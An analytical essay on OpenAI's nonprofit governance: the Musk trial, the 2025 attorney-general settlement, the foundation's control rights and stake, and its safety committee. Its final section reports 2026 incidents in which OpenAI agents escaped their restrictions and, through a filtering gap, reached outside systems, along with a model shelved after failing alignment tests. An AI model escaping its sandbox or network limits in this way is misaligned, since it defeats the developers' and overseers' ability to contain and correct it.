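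The jury heard a former safety employee, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman and an expert on nonprofit governance each suggest that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. It also argued that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a trust, and pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The stake's size is a good answer to the complaint that the nonprofit received too little, but it does not address Chan Loui's argument about purpose.

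On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors found that any harm to Musk had occurred before the legal deadline for filing his claims, according to The American Bazaar. They did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

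The University of Western Australia's commentary on the verdict, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, concludes that it is difficult to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules for nonprofits. Chan Loui had identified much of that difficulty in March 2025, when she distinguished Musk's right to sue from the public's interest in the assets. His case depended on his own dealings with OpenAI and failed because of when he filed it. The attorneys general did not need his emails to establish standing, but they had settled almost seven months before the verdict. The trial therefore ended without a ruling on whether the nonprofit could have given up control and turned to health care.

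## Control with a minority stake, May 2025 to December 2026

While the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing OpenAI's plan, its opponents sent them an open letter, Not for Private Gain, dated 17 April 2025. Its dozens of signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. The letter named six safeguards in OpenAI's existing structure that the public stood to lose. Five largely match the protections Altman had described to the Senate in 2023: the priority of the charitable purpose over profit, a duty to that purpose that the attorneys general can enforce, the profit cap, a majority of independent directors, and the nonprofit's ownership of AGI. The sixth comes from the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any other safety-conscious project with compatible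 values that comes close to building AGI first.

On 5 May, eighteen days after the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The company would still become a PBC, and everyone would hold ordinary stock instead of capped claims on profit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

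Chan Loui discussed the announcement the next day in the 80,000 Hours episode *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* She found it encouraging, and its speed surprised her. But she noticed that OpenAI had called the nonprofit a "large" shareholder and avoided saying it would hold a majority. "The words are great, but what's going to back that up?" she asked.

### Why a shareholder has less control than a partner

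Since 2019 the nonprofit had managed the company through its general partner, so it could give direct orders, which a shareholder in a Delaware corporation normally can't do. Shareholders elect the directors, can sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental changes such as mergers, but the directors run the business.

In a follow-up letter in May, Not For Private Gain (2025) explained why the power to choose every director might not protect the mission. A director chosen by the nonprofit would have the same default duty as one chosen by investors, which is to balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests, and might decide that this duty required putting profit first. The nonprofit could fire that director, but the replacement would have the same duty. The attorneys general would lose power too, because they supervise the nonprofit and cannot make it use powers it does not have.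 The signatories therefore wanted the company's certificate to put the mission above all other interests, and wanted the nonprofit to have at least its old management powers or an equally independent way to enforce the mission.

Chan Loui proposed giving the nonprofit extra votes or a veto over particular decisions about how the company develops AI, however small its stake. Investors would get ordinary shares, which would simplify the economic side. OpenAI could attach the nonprofit's rights to a special class of shares or put them in a contract. She thought a contract might be better, since the nonprofit would want to be able to sell shares without selling its veto.

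Wiblin suggested leaving ordinary product launches out of the veto, because they bring in most of the revenue and are not what the nonprofit worries about. Chan Loui agreed that the nonprofit did not need a say over every product. Wiblin also wondered whether the power to remove the chief executive would be enough, since owners rarely intervene in individual decisions. She thought a right to stop or slow particular work would be more practical. Altman's quick return after his dismissal in 2023 supports her view.

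She argued that investors should accept this arrangement, since their shares would be normal in every other respect. If they refused, she said, OpenAI did not intend to develop AI the way it claimed. That conclusion is a little too strong, because an investor could want safe AI and still object to a veto with unclear limits. Chan Loui admitted that setting those limits would be hard and would take lawyers working with AI experts.

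She thought the nonprofit needed more than voting rights to have real control. The charitable purpose had to come before profit, even when that meant slowing down. As in February, she wanted a majority of the nonprofit's directors to be independent of OpenAI's business partners too. She suggested that an outside body, perhaps an academic group or an AI watchdog, could fill some seats. The board also needed its own experts and full, candid information about the technology, which she thought the previous board had lacked when it dismissed Altman.

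In return, she was willing to give up the profit cap. She called this "not a bad deal" if the nonprofit got enough for it, by which she meant control over the charitable purpose. She also accepted that the nonprofit could hand out grants and free services, as long as they came on top of its main work. She was undecided about the promise to stop and assist, which she admired but doubted OpenAI would ever carry out. She expected AGI to belong to all the shareholders in future and did not make its return to the nonprofit a condition.

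### The October 2025 settlement

The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with the nonprofit on 27 October, and Delaware announced a statement of no objection the next day. The two documents have nearly the same main terms. Chan Loui had set out her tests almost six months earlier, before these terms existed, so the comparison that follows is not her verdict.

The nonprofit's purpose did not change. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit keeps the mission in its certificate of incorporation, and the company has an identical mission. The settlement therefore did not require a cy pres case, in which a court would have to approve a new purpose. Two attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring, but no judge found it lawful as part of the settlement.

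The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It has these powers as long as it holds a special class of shares, Class N, whatever percentage of the company it owns. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors. This arrangement is close to Chan Loui's idea of votes out of proportion to ownership.

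Investors can also remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the company's certificate allows this by a two-thirds vote of shareholders, but shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit began with 26 percent of the shares, so if every share has one vote, investors would need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares to remove a director against its wishes. The nonprofit would then choose the replacement.

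On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This solves the problem of replacement directors for those issues, but on everything else the directors still balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover other conflicts with the mission, such as lobbying. Chan Loui cared most about safety, so the clause gives her much of what she asked for, but its value depends on what counts as a safety issue. Cutting a model's testing to release it sooner clearly counts, while raising money on terms that require very fast growth probably doesn't, though it could affect safety just as much.

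The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, has powers nearly equivalent to her veto. The company needs the committee's approval for actions relating to safety and security. The committee can also require the company to reduce a model's risks or halt its release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A board resolution of 15 September 2024 sets out the committee's authority in more detail, but OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain assessed the settlement in November 2025.

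The committee's power over training is less clear. It oversees "model development and deployment", but the strongest measure in the memorandum is halting a release. A model can also do harm before release, during training or internal use, and no clause explicitly lets the committee stop either.

The overlap between the two boards weakens all these powers. When the restructuring closed, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who may attend the company's board meetings as an observer. The other directors had to serve the mission in one role and balance it against shareholders' interests in the other. Not For Private Gain warned that if they became loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the company's directors would mean almost nothing,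 because they would in effect be supervising themselves. The settlement requires that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their different duties.

A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. This could exclude someone with a stake in one of OpenAI's business partners, which the old definition allowed. But the company's board decides who meets the standard, and Not For Private Gain was concerned that OpenAI already counted some directors as independent despite their ties to it through other businesses. The clause also covers only the company's board, whereas Chan Loui wanted independent directors on the nonprofit's board. The memorandum does not give any seats to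 an outside body.

Kolter receives everything the company regularly shares with its own board, plus anything more it shares with that board about AI safety and security. The company must also give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. These rights are strong, but board papers would not have solved the problem of 2023, when the directors doubted that Altman was being candid with them, because an observer who reads all the papers still doesn't know what managers have left out. Direct access to the research is more useful if someone at the nonprofit has the time and knowledge to use it.

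Chan Loui wanted the nonprofit to hire its own experts, but the settlement does not require it to. Not For Private Gain argued that part-time directors could not realistically oversee, alone, a company with thousands of employees, and called for full-time staff and outside consultants.

Chan Loui had warned that the attorneys general would have the most influence before the restructuring went through, because afterwards they could reach the company only through the nonprofit. The memorandum partly makes up for that loss of influence. Senior managers from the company must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission, and the attorney general can hire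 experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. A state court in San Francisco would settle any dispute over the terms.

Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, one of the main drafters of the April letter, signed the November assessment with three others. They called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan but still contrary to the mission. They thought the nonprofit had lost its right to govern AGI, except through its powers over safety and the choice of directors. Microsoft's rights also no longer excluded AGI, an exclusion that had left OpenAI free not to commercialise it. The promise to stop and assist survived because the company must publish the Charter as its principles, but they pointed out that it would legally bind the company only if the company's certificate included it.

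### The foundation's stake and its spending

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company. The stake was worth about $130 billion at closing, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. The New York Times reported on 1 December 2026 that the stake had been worth $167 billion at the end of 2025.

At closing, the foundation's stake was already worth more than $112 billion, the top of the range based on the figures Chan Loui had heard in 2024, but the company's value had more than tripled since then. As a percentage, the stake was smaller than both the half of future profits she had inferred from the nonprofit's tax return and the 37 percent that Musk's bid represented at the higher valuation. However, Musk was also bidding for control, and the foundation kept much of its control, so the lower percentage does not prove that it got a bad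 price.

The foundation gave up its right to all profits above the cap. In Wiblin's earlier example, OpenAI made $100 trillion. The nonprofit would have received about $99 trillion of that under the old terms, while a 26 percent share would be $26 trillion. If OpenAI made only $200 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms, while a 26 percent share would be $52 billion. The foundation therefore exchanged part of a very large but unlikely payment for money it is much more likely to receive.

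The foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. This returns some of what it gave up in the most profitable outcomes. The amount is unclear, because OpenAI had disclosed neither the number of shares nor the details of the old caps when Not For Private Gain assessed the deal. Whitmer and his colleagues also saw a conflict of interest, because the warrant rewards rapid growth but the foundation's committee is supposed to stop a dangerous model even if that slows growth. An ordinary shareholding creates a milder version of the same conflict.

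OpenAI announced a $25 billion commitment to work on health and curing diseases and on "technical solutions to AI resilience". This was about a fifth of the stake's value at closing, and 500 times an earlier commitment of $50 million for nonprofits and other mission-focused organisations. OpenAI did not say when the foundation would spend the $25 billion, and the California memorandum does not set a schedule for selling shares or making grants. The nonprofit could therefore be very rich and still have little money to spend, as Wiblin had worried.

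Chan Loui did not object to health grants as an addition to the nonprofit's main work. The money for AI resilience is closer to the nonprofit's purpose, but the company's interests could influence how the foundation spends it. Not For Private Gain warned that OpenAI might be reluctant to fund research that exposed risks in its own models, and might prefer to pay for courses that taught people to use ChatGPT.

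### The safety decisions of 2026

In September 2026 the nonprofit added a director, Paul Christiano, who was openly worried about the direction of AI development. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that he would also serve on the Safety and Security Committee. While at OpenAI, he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether an AI model could threaten the people who made it.

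He thought that rapid progress could cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, and estimated the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He also thought the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. His appointment gave the committee the kind of expertise that Not For Private Gain had asked for, but not the full-time staff it had also asked for.

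It may also have reduced the overlap between the boards. If Christiano does not join the company's board, he and Kolter are the two separate directors that Delaware requires. California's wording is stricter. It refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" in addition to Kolter. Taken literally, this required someone who was already a director in October 2025 to leave the company's board within a year, so a new director would not count. Under either version, all the other directors can sit on both boards.

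Christiano joined after a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions and entered outside computer systems. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, the Safety and Security Committee has the final say on releasing new models such as Astra, which OpenAI had deployed the week before. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents.

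On 20 September another agent escaped through a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It was supposed to train on a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already tightened its test security after an earlier attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, but the changes had not been enough. The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

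It is unclear whether the committee or the company's managers ordered the pause. In the passages IANS quotes, OpenAI wrote only that "we" had decided on it. The company's head of global affairs had used the same word on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), promising that "we will slow or stop" systems that OpenAI could not make safe enough. He cited the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and did not mention the nonprofit's committee. This makes it more likely that managers made the decision, but does not rule out the committee.

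There is slightly more evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Her explanation suggests that OpenAI's managers made the decision. They may still have consulted the committee, or held the model back because they expected the committee to reject it, in which case the veto had an effect without being used. But the managers appear to have been willing to stop in this case. Chan Loui wanted the nonprofit to be able to stop them when they were unwilling, and neither decision shows whether it can.
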